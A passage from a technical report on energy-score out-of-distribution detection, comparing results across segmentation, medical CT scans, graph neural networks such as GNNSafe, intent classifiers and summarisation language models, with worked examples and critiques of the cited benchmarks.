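Finding the unknown animal requires a score for each object instead of one for the whole image. Object detectors draw boxes around objects and label them, so each box can be scored. But according to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), detectors may label an unknown object as a known class or ignore it, and an ignored object has no box to score. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) shows images in which a test applied to each box flags the unknown object and keeps the known ones. However, its benchmark counts every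 detection on an in-distribution image as in-distribution, so correctly flagging an unknown object in such an image counts as a false alarm.

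## How is the energy score used for pixels and for nodes in a graph?

The network computes separate logits for each pixel or graph node, so each gets its own energy score. Neighbouring pixels or linked nodes are usually all familiar or all unfamiliar, so many methods average scores over neighbours. On street scenes, the untuned energy score performs about as well as the max-logit score and raises many false alarms. On graphs, GNNSafe introduced the idea of spreading energies along the edges, which improved AUROC in all eleven of its published tests.

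A street photograph can show a familiar road, familiar cars and a sofa that fell off a lorry. A single score for the whole image has to average over these or leave some of them out, as JointEnergy does when a known object appears next to an unknown one. A score for each pixel can flag only the sofa. Similarly, a social network can contain a few accounts of a new kind among thousands like those in the training data.

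### One energy score per pixel

A semantic segmentation network assigns a class, such as road, car or vegetation, to every pixel of an image. The energy score of a pixel is the log-sum-exp of its logits. In tests of these scores, unfamiliar pixels are the positives, so FPR95 here is the share of familiar pixels wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

Unfamiliar objects are often tiny, so AUROC makes a detector look better than it is in practice. A 2,048 by 1,024 image has about 2.1 million pixels, and a box on the road might cover 2,000 of them. A detector that flags 95% of the box and only 1% of everything else flags 1,900 pixels correctly and about 21,000 wrongly, so only about 8% of the pixels it flags are unfamiliar. Researchers therefore also report average precision (AP), the share of flagged pixels that are unfamiliar, averaged over thresholds.

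Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*, compared the scores on a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. The test images came from four sets:

- Lost and Found has 1,203 test images of small obstacles in front of a car.
- Fishyscapes Lost & Found has 100 images from the same source, with more careful labels.
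- Fishyscapes Static has 30 street scenes with objects pasted in.
- Road Anomaly has 60 web photographs of animals, rocks and other hazards.

Each cell gives the AP, then the FPR95, in percent. The last column is PEBAL, the method that the paper proposes.

| Test images | MSP | Max-logit score | Energy score | PEBAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 38.2 / 18.6 | 65.5 / 15.6 | 66.4 / 15.7 | 78.3 / 0.8 |
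| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 4.6 / 40.6 | 14.6 / 42.2 | 16.1 / 41.8 | 58.8 / 4.8 |
| Fishyscapes Static | 19.1 / 24.0 | 38.6 / 18.3 | 41.7 / 17.8 | 92.1 / 1.5 |
| Road Anomaly | 15.7 / 71.4 | 19.0 / 70.5 | 19.5 / 70.2 | 45.1 / 44.6 |

The energy score has a much better AP than the maximum softmax probability (MSP) on three of the four sets, but the max-logit score improves on MSP by nearly as much. Energy and max-logit never differ by more than half a point in FPR95 here. With a ResNet-101 instead, energy did worse than both other scores on Fishyscapes Static, with an FPR95 of 37.3% against 28.5% for max-logit and 34.1% for MSP.

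The energy score has an AP of 66% on Lost and Found but only 16% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, although the photographs in both come from the same source. According to Tian and colleagues, the Lost and Found test covers only the drivable area, which is mostly plain road. This suggests that many of the false alarms come from the rest of the scene.

### Why object boundaries cause false alarms

Borders between objects are one source of false alarms. If the features of a border pixel are halfway between those of the two objects, its energy score and MSP both fall, as they did for the photograph of a desk and a lamp. If the logit for the right class is 12 on either side, the border pixel has an energy score of only 6.7, so it looks less familiar than a pixel on an unknown object whose largest logit is 8.

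Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Standardized Max Logits*, tried to remove these false alarms without retraining the network. They first corrected for a separate problem, the different typical range of the largest logit for each predicted class. Because of this difference, an unknown object that the network labels "road" can score higher than a real train. They standardized each pixel's largest logit using the mean and standard deviation for its predicted class, measured on the training images.

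They then replaced the score of each pixel near a class boundary with the average score of nearby pixels that are not on a boundary. They did this in four rounds, working inwards from the edge of a band around the boundary. Finally, they smoothed the whole map with a Gaussian filter. The table shows the effect of each step on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, using a ResNet-101.

| Score | AUROC | AP | FPR95 |
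|---|---|---|---|
| Max-logit score | 92.0% | 18.8% | 38.1% |
| Standardised by class | 96.5% | 27.6% | 15.5% |
| Standardised, boundaries replaced | 96.8% | 31.6% | 14.6% |
| Standardised, smoothed | 96.7% | 36.0% | 15.7% |
| All three steps | 96.9% | 36.6% | 14.5% |

Standardising by class accounts for almost all of the improvement in FPR95. Replacing the boundary scores and smoothing improve AP by 9 points but FPR95 by only 1, so boundaries contribute less to the problem than differences between classes. Smoothing without replacing the boundary scores raised FPR95 slightly. Jung and colleagues suggest this happens because smoothing spreads the low scores of boundary pixels to their neighbours.

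The order of the steps matters. Replacing boundary scores and smoothing the max-logit map without first correcting for differences in scale between classes made all three measures worse, probably because averaging a "road" pixel with a "train" pixel mixes two scales. The experiment did not include the energy score, but that score is close to the largest logit, so it probably needs the same correction before smoothing.

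False alarms also make the segmentation less accurate. Jung and colleagues set each threshold to catch 95% of the unfamiliar pixels, then used mean intersection over union to measure how well the remaining labels matched the true regions of ordinary Cityscapes images. It fell from 80.3% to 26.2% with the max-logit score, but only to 68.7% with their full method. They warn that smoothing may erase obstacles that are as small as noise.

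Boundaries still cause false alarms in recent systems. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) describes thin ones along road edges, where the predicted road stops a few pixels short of the kerb. The method widens the predicted road by 10 pixels and discards flagged regions smaller than 200 pixels. Widening the road further would remove more false alarms but could hide a small obstacle at the roadside.

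### PEBAL: learning to abstain on a pixel

Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the network instead of correcting its scores. Their method, pixel-wise energy-biased abstention learning (PEBAL), adds one class to the network, which means "none of the known classes". The loss for a familiar pixel with correct class y is

−log(p_y + p_abstain / a)

Here p_y is the probability of the correct class, p_abstain is the probability of the extra class, and a is a penalty for abstaining. The paper prints logits in this formula but presumably means probabilities, since a logarithm needs a positive number. Probability on the extra class hardly lowers the loss when a is large, but lowers it almost as much as probability on the correct class when a is small.

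Earlier abstention methods used the same penalty for every input. PEBAL gives each pixel its own penalty, the square of its energy score over the known classes. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.3 and the extra abstention class 0.6. If the pixel's energy score is 12, the penalty is 144 and the loss is 1.19. If the score is 2, the penalty is 4 and the loss falls to 0.80. Abstaining therefore reduces the loss more for pixels that look unfamiliar.

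Squaring gives an energy score of −3 the same penalty as a score of 3, so the rule makes sense only while the scores stay positive. The paper does not discuss this.

The full objective also contains the margin loss from energy-margin fine-tuning, applied to each pixel with margins of −12 and −6. The two remaining terms are small. One penalises differences in energy between adjacent pixels, because unfamiliar pixels tend to occur together, and the other keeps the energies from growing large.

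To make outliers, Tian and colleagues cut objects that do not belong to any Cityscapes class from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and pasted them into Cityscapes scenes, so each outlier image also contains familiar pixels. They found that training on whole COCO images was unstable and removed the street context. They updated only the last block of the network, about 1.3 million parameters, for 20 epochs. In use, the detector ignores the extra class and scores each pixel by its smoothed energy over the known classes.

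The next table shows how much each part contributes on Lost and Found.

| Training | AUROC | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned energy score) | 94.5% | 66.4% | 15.7% |
| Extra class, high entropy on outliers | 96.9% | 69.0% | 8.0% |
| Energy margins only | 97.9% | 70.2% | 8.9% |
| Abstention with a fixed penalty | 98.7% | 72.7% | 3.8% |
| Margins and abstention with the energy penalty | 99.6% | 77.2% | 1.2% |
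| The same, with the two small terms | 99.8% | 78.3% | 0.8% |

Each of the simpler methods that train on pasted objects removes at least 40% of the false alarms. Combining margins and abstention removes most of the rest, so the two losses complement each other. The paper's text gives the final FPR95 as 1.03% instead of 0.81%, but this does not affect the comparison. Fine-tuning lowered the mean intersection over union on Cityscapes by only 0.2 to 0.7 points.

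Performance depends heavily on the kind of unfamiliar object. On the hidden test set of Fishyscapes, PEBAL reached an AP of 92.4% on pasted objects and 44.2% on real obstacles. The network had trained on pasted objects, so its higher AP on them may come partly from traces of the pasting, such as unnatural edges. It learned more than these traces, because its FPR95 on the real obstacles was 7.6%, compared with 44.9% for MSP.

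PEBAL needed little variety in its training outliers. Its average AP on Fishyscapes Lost & Found was 53.6% with outliers from 1% of the COCO classes, which can mean a single class such as dining tables, and 57.9% with outliers from 75% of the classes. By contrast, the CIFAR-10 network trained to reject house numbers still accepted most other unfamiliar images. The difference may arise because PEBAL trains on objects pasted into street scenes, which forces the network to separate each object from the street around it.

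### Newer results on roads

Later methods outperform PEBAL. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an AP of 93.1% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, compared with 70.6% for the intermediate method RPL and 58.8% for PEBAL. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) notes that newer methods which classify whole regions instead of single pixels still tend to flag familiar scenery, such as trees and sky, as anomalies.

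Researchers have also applied these scores to laser scans. For *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 12,661 LiDAR scans of real streets in clear weather, rain, snow and darkness. Its unfamiliar class consists of objects such as shopping carts, ladders and fallen signs. They applied MSP, max-logit, entropy and energy to the outputs of segmentation networks trained only on familiar classes. They also tested LIDO, which scores each point by its features. They conclude that unseen objects remain a major challenge for current systems. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that a training loss on relative energies worked better than one with the usual margins when both used synthetic outliers.

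### Combining pixel energy with features

The image-classification results showed that features hold evidence about familiarity that the logits miss, and the same seems to be true for pixels. Zhang, Huang and Cao (2026), in *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, combined energy with a measure of direction. They found the main directions in which the features of familiar pixels vary, then computed

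‖P(h − μ)‖ / ‖h − μ‖

where h is the pixel's feature vector, μ is the average feature vector of familiar pixels, and P projects onto those main directions. The ratio is 1 if the pixel differs from the average only in familiar ways, and close to 0 if it differs in ways that familiar pixels rarely do.

They rescaled the ratio and the energy score to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on familiar validation images, then added them with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. A pixel whose ratio is one standard deviation below average and whose energy score is two below gets a combined score of −0.6 − 0.8 = −1.4.

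| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entropy of an ensemble of networks | 0.812 |
| Energy score | 0.817 |
| Ratio | 0.828 |
| Ratio and energy combined | 0.854 |

The combination needs only one pass through one network, whereas the ensemble runs several. The ensemble's alarms also clustered more around object edges. But at a threshold that catches 98% of the unfamiliar pixels, the ensemble raised fewer false alarms. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because some difficult familiar pixels have unusually low energy scores. They used one small data set and did not report how results varied between training runs, so the combination's gain of 0.026 over the ratio alone is only modest evidence.

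### One score for a whole medical scan

Some systems use pixel scores only to make one decision about the whole image. For example, a program that outlines lung tumours should reject a scan of the wrong body part. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, fine-tuned such a program on 317 CT scans of lung cancer. They then averaged each of three scores (MSP, the largest logit and the energy score) over the voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that it marked as tumour. The table gives the AUROC for separating 140 new lung cancer scans from scans of other kinds.

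| Unfamiliar scans | MSP | Max-logit score | Energy score | RF-Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism (chest) | 88.6% | 88.8% | 88.6% | 95.8% |
| COVID-19 negative (chest) | 86.6% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 93.3% |
| COVID-19 positive (chest) | 89.4% | 89.9% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Breast cancer | 91.9% | 94.3% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| Kidney cancer | 95.7% | 95.9% | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| Healthy pancreas | 94.6% | 93.5% | 93.5% | 100.0% |

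Energy and the max-logit score are practically identical. This is expected if each voxel has one logit for tumour and one for background, because the two scores can then differ by at most log 2, or about 0.69. Their differences from MSP are also small compared with the uncertainty: the 95% interval for energy on pulmonary embolism is 84.9% to 92.2%.

RF-Deep, the paper's proposed method, trains a random forest on the network's features around the predicted tumour. The comparison is uneven because RF-Deep is trained on examples of unfamiliar scans and the other three scores are not. However, with only 20 familiar and 20 unfamiliar scans, its average AUROC was above 90%. Its training data included no scans of COVID-19 patients or breast cancer.

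The tumour boundary again distorts the average. In familiar scans, the largest logit averaged 3.25 in the interior of the predicted tumour and 1.13 in a thin shell at its edge. In the embolism scans, the values were 1.92 and 0.74. If 70% of a small tumour's voxels in a familiar scan lie in the shell, the tumour's average is 1.77. If only 20% of the voxels in a larger false "tumour" in an embolism scan lie in the shell, its average is 1.68. The two averages are almost equal, although the familiar scan has much higher logits in both regions.

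An average over the predicted tumour also fails if the program finds no tumour, which happened in 10% of the embolism scans and about a third of the kidney and pancreas scans. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan suggest treating an empty prediction as a sign of an unfamiliar scan, since fewer than 3 of 98 lung cancer scans produced one.

### Why the nodes of a graph are not independent

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that link them. In Cora, a standard benchmark, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers and the edges are citations. The task, called node classification, is to predict each paper's topic from its words and citations when only some papers have labels.

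Nodes in a citation graph are not independent draws from a distribution, which is what OOD detection usually assumes about its inputs. Papers tend to cite papers on similar subjects, so if one paper is OOD, its neighbours are more likely to be OOD too. The classifier also uses the links. Each layer of a graph neural network combines a node's features with those of its neighbours, so with two layers, a node's logits depend on every node up to two steps away. A single unfamiliar paper can therefore change the energy of familiar papers around it.

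### GNNSafe spreads energies along the edges

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks*, proposed a method called GNNSafe. It trains an ordinary graph neural network with cross-entropy, computes the free energy of every node from its logits, and then repeatedly replaces each energy with a mixture:

new E_i = α · E_i + (1 − α) · (mean energy of the neighbours of node i)

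The default is α = 0.5 with two rounds of mixing. The procedure has no trainable parameters, and it runs after classification, so it doesn't change the predicted classes.

In an example graph of three papers, Q is linked to both P and R, but P and R are not linked to each other. Lower free energy means an input is more familiar.

| Node | Free energy | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
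| P | −8 | −5 | −4.875 |
| Q | −2 | −4.75 | −4.75 |
| R | −7 | −4.5 | −4.625 |

In the first round, Q's neighbours have a mean energy of −7.5, so Q's energy becomes 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × (−7.5) = −4.75. P's only neighbour is Q, so P's energy becomes 0.5 × (−8) + 0.5 × (−2) = −5.

If all three papers are familiar and Q's logits were low by chance, the mixing has helped, because a system that accepts energies below −4 would have rejected Q before and now accepts it. If Q is the only paper on an unknown topic, the mixing has done harm, because Q now has lower energy than R and no threshold can reject Q and keep R.

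Further rounds bring the three energies closer to −4.75, their average weighted by each node's number of links. In any connected graph, enough rounds of mixing give every node the same energy. When Wu and colleagues tried 1 to 64 rounds, AUROC rose and then fell.

### When spreading helps

Wu and colleagues prove that a round of mixing lowers a node's energy if its neighbours' average energy is lower than its own, and raises it if their average is higher. This follows directly from the formula and does not show that the change is in the right direction. Mixing generally moves energies in the right direction only if linked nodes tend to be both in-distribution or both out-of-distribution.

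A simple model shows how often neighbours must share a node's status, familiar or unfamiliar, for mixing to help. Suppose that a share s of every node's neighbours have the same status as the node, and that the average energies of familiar and unfamiliar nodes differ by Δ. With α = 0.5, one round of mixing shrinks the difference from Δ to s·Δ. If random variation in energy is independent between nodes and each node has d neighbours, mixing also multiplies the standard deviation of that variation by 0.5 × √(1 + 1/d). With four neighbours, that factor is about 0.56, so mixing makes the two groups easier to separate if s is above 0.56 and harder if it is below.

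For s = 0.9, the difference becomes 1.6 times as large relative to the variation. Real gains should be smaller, because the network has already mixed the features of neighbouring nodes, so their energies vary together. In a graph where fraudulent accounts mostly contact ordinary users, s would be low for these accounts, and spreading the energies would hide them.

Smoothing a map of pixel scores is the same operation as smoothing node scores over a graph, with adjacent pixels as neighbours. Neighbouring pixels differ at boundaries, which is why Jung and colleagues had to treat boundaries separately.

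### Results on five graphs

Wu and colleagues tested GNNSafe on Cora and four other graphs. Amazon-Photo links products that customers often buy together, and Coauthor-CS links computer scientists who have written papers together. For Cora and these two graphs, Wu's team created unfamiliar nodes by generating a random graph, by blending the features of nodes, or by leaving some classes out of training. For Twitch, a network of video streamers, they trained on one region and tested on three others. For ogbn-Arxiv, a large citation graph, they trained on papers from before 2015 and tested on papers from after 2017.

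The last column shows GNNSafe++, which adds the margin loss and trains on auxiliary outliers. All figures are AUROCs in percent.

| Graph and unfamiliar nodes | MSP | Energy, no spreading | GNNSafe | GNNSafe++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch, other regions | 33.6 | 51.2 | 66.8 | 95.4 |
| ogbn-Arxiv, later papers | 63.9 | 64.2 | 71.1 | 74.8 |
| Cora, random graph | 70.9 | 71.7 | 87.5 | 90.6 |
| Cora, blended features | 85.4 | 86.2 | 93.4 | 95.6 |
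| Cora, left-out classes | 91.4 | 91.4 | 92.8 | 92.8 |
| Amazon, random graph | 98.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Amazon, blended features | 97.3 | 97.9 | 98.6 | 99.6 |
| Amazon, left-out classes | 94.0 | 93.8 | 97.4 | 97.5 |
| Coauthor, random graph | 95.3 | 96.2 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Coauthor, blended features | 97.1 | 97.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Coauthor, left-out classes | 94.9 | 95.9 | 97.2 | 97.9 |

Without spreading, the energy score's AUROC is within one point of MSP's everywhere except on Twitch. Spreading raises AUROC in every row, by 0.7 to 15.8 points. The gains on two of the Amazon rows are uncertain, because the paper lists the same AUROCs, 98.55% and 97.35%, for energy fine-tuning without spreading, which suggests a copying error.

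The test design favours spreading in several rows. If the unfamiliar nodes form a graph of their own, as in the random-graph tests and on Twitch, all of a node's neighbours share its status, so s is 1. Left-out classes are a harder test because their nodes belong to the same graph as the familiar ones. On Cora, the gain from spreading is 15.8 points with a random graph but 1.4 points with left-out classes. Amazon does not follow this pattern, but its scores were already close to 100%.

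The Twitch average hides large differences between regions. Spreading raised AUROC from 57.7% to 87.9% on the Russian network, but only from 38.8% to 49.1% on the Spanish one, which is no better than chance. GNNSafe++ reached at least 93% on all three regions. Its training outliers came from another Twitch region, so they probably resembled the test data more closely than the outliers a developer could usually get.

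The Twitch results also suggest that the mean logit varies between nodes. The classifier has only two classes, so MSP and energy would rank nodes identically if the two logits had a constant sum, but on the French network MSP had an AUROC of 21.8% and energy had 57.2%. This evidence is indirect because the two scores were computed with classifiers from separate training runs, which had slightly different accuracies.

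*Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2025) calls GNNSafe the current state of the art for nodes and builds on it, seeking energies that are bounded and uniform. Bounds could matter because GNNSafe mixes each node's energy with its neighbours' energies, so a single extreme value can make an unfamiliar node look very familiar. For example, if an unfamiliar node has an energy of −2 and its two neighbours have energies of −3 and −40, one round of mixing moves the node to −11.75, even though its own logits and those of the neighbour at −3 indicated that it was unfamiliar.

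## Does the energy score work for text classifiers and language models?

On text classifiers, as on images, the energy score beats the maximum softmax probability (MSP) in some tests and loses to it in others. With a language model that summarised news, the energy score detected chat transcripts almost perfectly but did no better than chance on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, where scores based on the model's features worked better. The energy score requires raw logits, so it cannot be computed through an interface that returns only probabilities.

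### Requests that a dialogue system does not know

A dialogue system usually begins by classifying what the user wants, which researchers call the intent. A banking assistant may have intents such as "raise my credit limit" and "redeem my points". If a customer asks for a recipe, the system should reply that it can't help, so it needs to detect that none of its intents fits.

Ouyang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-based Unknown Intent Detection with Data Manipulation*, tested the energy score on this task. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained network that turns text into features, on two collections of requests:

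- CLINC150 has 150 intents in ten domains. The test set contains 4,500 requests with known intents and 1,000 that fit none of them.
- SNIPS has seven intents for a voice assistant. Ouyang and colleagues trained on five and used the other two, which search for creative works and for film screenings, as unfamiliar requests.

The table gives averages over five training runs. The last row adds energy-margin fine-tuning on outliers that the researchers generated themselves.

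| Score | CLINC150, AUROC | CLINC150, FPR95 | SNIPS, AUROC | SNIPS, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 95.5% | 16.4% | 95.1% | 37.0% |
| Energy score | 96.7% | 14.3% | 94.4% | 49.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.9% | 11.8% | 97.9% | 8.8% |
| Energy score, tuned | 97.3% | 11.4% | 98.9% | 3.9% |

Without tuning, the energy score did slightly better than MSP on CLINC150 and clearly worse on SNIPS. Ouyang and colleagues explain that SNIPS is an easier data set on which most methods do well. That explains the generally high AUROCs, but not why the energy score's FPR95 was almost 13 points worse than MSP's. As with the apple-leaf classifier, having few classes did not guarantee a gain.

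Energy's advantage on CLINC150 is larger when measured by average precision, with unfamiliar requests as the positives. Energy reached 89.7%, compared with 81.4% for MSP and 87.1% for the Mahalanobis score. Average precision is sensitive to familiar requests that score lower than most unfamiliar ones. With 150 intents, many familiar requests probably fit two intents almost equally well, which lowers MSP much more than energy.

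### Generating outliers from familiar requests

Ouyang and colleagues generated their outliers by changing single words in the training requests. Their method, GOT, has three steps:

1. Find the words that carry the intent. For each word, GOT compares its probability under a language model that knows the intent with its probability under GPT-2, a general language model. It adds up the log ratios over all the word's occurrences in requests with that intent.
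2. Replace such a word with one that fits the sentence but is unlikely under the known intents. The score for a candidate word is the log of its probability given the surrounding words, minus the log of its average probability under the intents.
3. Give each new sentence a weight between 0 and 1, based on an estimate of how much it harms the classifier.

GOT replaces "spend" in "How much did I spend this week" with "drink" or "lose". Suppose "drink" has a probability of 0.02 in this context and 0.0001 under the known intents, while "pay" has 0.1 and 0.05. The candidate scores are then log 200 = 5.3 for "drink" and log 2 = 0.7 for "pay", so GOT ranks "drink" higher.

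The weights reduce the damage from bad replacements. Changing "benefits" to "services" in "what benefits are provided by my insurance" leaves a question about insurance, and the new sentence got a weight of only 0.19. However, GOT estimates harm from the cross-entropy on familiar validation requests, which measures classification, not detection. It gave a weight of 0.78 to "what's on the agenda list", although a user could easily mean a list of reminders, which is a known intent. Weighting still lowered FPR95 on SNIPS from 8.3% to 3.9%.

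The outliers mattered more than the choice of score. When Ouyang and colleagues used the same CLINC150 outliers to push the softmax output towards uniform, as Outlier Exposure does, MSP reached an AUROC of 97.2% and an FPR95 of 11.8%, almost the same as the tuned energy score.

They also tried 14,750 Wikipedia sentences as outliers. Even with the best settings they found, this raised the energy score's FPR95 on CLINC150 from 14.3% to 17.0%. Encyclopedia sentences are very unlike requests to an assistant, so they probably failed for the same reason as the shrunken web photographs in the CIFAR tests.

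### Text from a new source

A text classifier can also receive a familiar kind of question from a new source. Li and colleagues tested this with BART, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, where the task is to predict whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. BART was 96.3% accurate. They then measured how many examples from two other collections it accepted at the 95% threshold.

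| Unfamiliar text | MSP | Max-logit score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, from image captions | 95.6% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| QNLI, from questions about Wikipedia | 82.6% | 88.4% | 88.3% |

An uninformative score would accept 95% of the unfamiliar examples, so every score failed on SNLI. On QNLI, MSP did somewhat better than energy. The paper's main text gives figures above 92% for QNLI, but its detailed table, which this report uses, does not support them. The max-logit and energy results are nearly identical, as expected with only three classes.

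The SNLI result is less worrying than it looks because SNLI uses the same three labels as MultiNLI, so every example has a correct answer among the classifier's options. SNLI is in-distribution by the label-based definition that image researchers use, and accepting it is right as long as the classifier still answers accurately. QNLI tests detection better because its pairs start with a question instead of a claim.

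### Energy functions and calibration

Energy can also be a training objective for text classifiers. In a calibrated classifier, answers with a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. Ou (2022), in *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*, covers an experiment by He and colleagues (2021), who fitted a density to the input text while fine-tuning a pretrained encoder. They compared three energy functions:

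- The scalar version adds a separate output to the encoder, which computes one number for each text.
- The hidden version uses the free energy of the class logits.
- The sharp-hidden version uses the largest logit with its sign reversed.

He et al. reported better calibration with little or no loss of accuracy. The algebra doesn't guarantee this result. In the hidden version, adding the same number to every logit could satisfy the density objective without changing any class probability. In the scalar version, the energy doesn't use the class logits. Any effect on calibration must therefore come from changes to the encoder, which both objectives train.

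### From next-token logits to a score for a whole text

A language model such as GPT-2 is a classifier that runs once for each piece of text. Its classes are the entries of its vocabulary, which are words or parts of words called tokens. At position t it computes a logit f_t(v) for every token v that could come next, and softmax turns these into probabilities. The energy score at that position is

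S_t = log Σ_v exp(f_t(v))

The sum covers the whole vocabulary, so S_t can be much larger than the largest logit. If one token has a logit of 15 and 100,000 others have a logit of 2, the energy score is 15.2 and the leading token has a probability of 0.82. If the other logits rise to 5, the energy score rises to 16.7 and the leading token's probability falls to 0.18. A context that leaves the model unsure of the next word can therefore score as more familiar than one where the model is confident.

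Uncertainty about the next word is not a reliable sign of unfamiliar text either. "My favourite film is" is ordinary English, but it has thousands of reasonable continuations. Averaging the MSPs over a text gives such passages a lower score.

To score a whole text, a system has to combine the scores at its positions. A sum would depend mostly on length. If each position scores about 20, a text of 100 tokens gets about 2,000 and a text of 50 gets about 1,000. Systems usually average the scores instead, but two positions that score 20 and 20 have the same average as two that score 10 and 30, so one very unfamiliar word can go unnoticed among familiar ones.

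A developer must also choose which positions to include. Scores at prompt positions describe the user's text, while scores at answer positions describe text that the model generated.

### Why log-probabilities are not enough

Many interfaces to language models return the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of the logits. Putting log-probabilities into the energy formula always gives the same result:

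log Σ_v exp(log p_t(v)) = log Σ_v p_t(v) = log 1 = 0

Softmax log-probabilities are the logits with S_t subtracted, so S_t can't be recovered from them alone. For example, inputs A and B from the first section have energy scores of 5.07 and 2.07 but identical log-probabilities of −0.07, −3.07 and −4.07.

Some interfaces return log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens. The formula then gives the logarithm of their total probability, such as −0.105 for a total of 0.9. This number measures confidence, not energy. Using a temperature other than 1 doesn't solve the problem. At temperature T, the formula applied to the full set of log-probabilities gives S_T − S_1, the difference between two energy scores, which also depends only on the softmax output.

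With log-probabilities for the entire vocabulary, a developer could compute the energy score minus the mean logit, since the softmax output determines that difference. Computing the full score requires the raw logits from before any sampling settings take effect, because a filter that discards unlikely tokens removes terms from the score's sum.

Even when the raw logits are available, the mean logit may not be informative, because cross-entropy doesn't constrain it in language models any more than in other classifiers. Two language models can therefore assign the same probability to every text and still have different energy scores. The rounding experiments on Phi-4-mini and similar models don't show whether the mean logit varies with how familiar the text is.

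### Detecting unfamiliar documents

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested energy on PEGASUS, a model that writes summaries. They fine-tuned it on XSum, a collection of BBC news articles with short summaries. The near-OOD test sets, CNN/DailyMail and Newsroom, also contain news, but from other publishers. The far-OOD test sets contain Reddit stories, forum discussions (ForumSum) and chat transcripts (SAMSum).

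They averaged the free energy over the tokens of the summary that the model generated. The table compares the AUROC of this average with that of other scores computed from the summary. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens, so it is high when the model assigned its own text low probability. The two Mahalanobis scores use the average of the model's features for the summary.

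| Score | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom | Reddit | ForumSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Average MSP | 0.343 | 0.616 | 0.877 | 0.715 | 0.826 |
| Average energy | 0.460 | 0.592 | 0.960 | 0.899 | 0.981 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

The energy score beat MSP and perplexity on four of the five sets and detected chat transcripts about as well as the Mahalanobis score did. But on CNN/DailyMail, all three logit-based scores did worse than chance.

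Ren and colleagues observed a failure that may explain part of this. When the model received a CNN article, it often wrote "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary. Each word of a stock phrase is easy to predict from the words before it, so a score computed on the output can be high even when the output is useless.

The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the distance to a second Gaussian, which Ren and colleagues fitted to the model's summaries of general web pages. The result estimates a log density ratio, which suits detection better than a density alone. Unlike energy, the relative score needs a background collection. The ordinary Mahalanobis score needs only the training data and still beat energy on all five sets.

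### A newer test of feature-based scores

Researchers still use PEGASUS, a 2020 model, for this comparison. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) again trained it on XSum and compared feature-based scores with perplexity and entropy. Their summarisation results do not include energy, so they provide only indirect evidence about it. The table shows results for output-based scores, averaged over CNN/DailyMail, Newsroom, Reddit and SAMSum, and the last column gives the AUROC for CNN/DailyMail alone.

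| Score | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 | CNN/DailyMail, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 63.8% | 63.2% | 41.7% |
| Entropy | 79.3% | 56.3% | 59.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 86.0% | 41.5% | 62.7% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 88.5% | 39.0% | 74.2% |
| AP-OOD | 96.4% | 16.3% | 93.5% |

The feature-based scores again did better on average. But the Mahalanobis score on CNN/DailyMail reached 62.7%, far below the 94.4% that Ren and colleagues reported for a score of the same name. For perplexity, the two papers' results are close (41.7% and 42.4%). The advantage of a simple feature distance on news from other publishers therefore seems to depend on implementation details, such as which summaries researchers use to fit the Gaussian.

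Hofmann and colleagues propose AP-OOD, which replaces the plain average over tokens. They show what that average can miss using two-token texts in which each token has two features. In familiar texts, the two tokens have features near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and in unfamiliar ones near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no score computed from the average can separate them. AP-OOD learns several directions in feature space and, for each one, gives more weight to the tokens that point that way. It then measures how far the weighted average lies from the corresponding average over the training data.

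AP-OOD reached an average FPR95 of 4.7% when applied to the features of the input document, compared with 27.8% for the best earlier method in the test. Translation was much harder: AP-OOD lowered the FPR95 only from 77.1% to 70.4%, so it still accepted most of the unfamiliar sentences. Hofmann and colleagues did not test whether better pooling would also help the energy score, whose average over tokens has the same weakness.

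### An unfamiliar prompt or a false answer

A low energy score from a language model could indicate that the prompt is unlike the training data or that the answer is false, and these often occur separately. A model may answer "Sydney" to a familiar question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" A model that learned from BBC news may also summarise an article from an unfamiliar publisher well.

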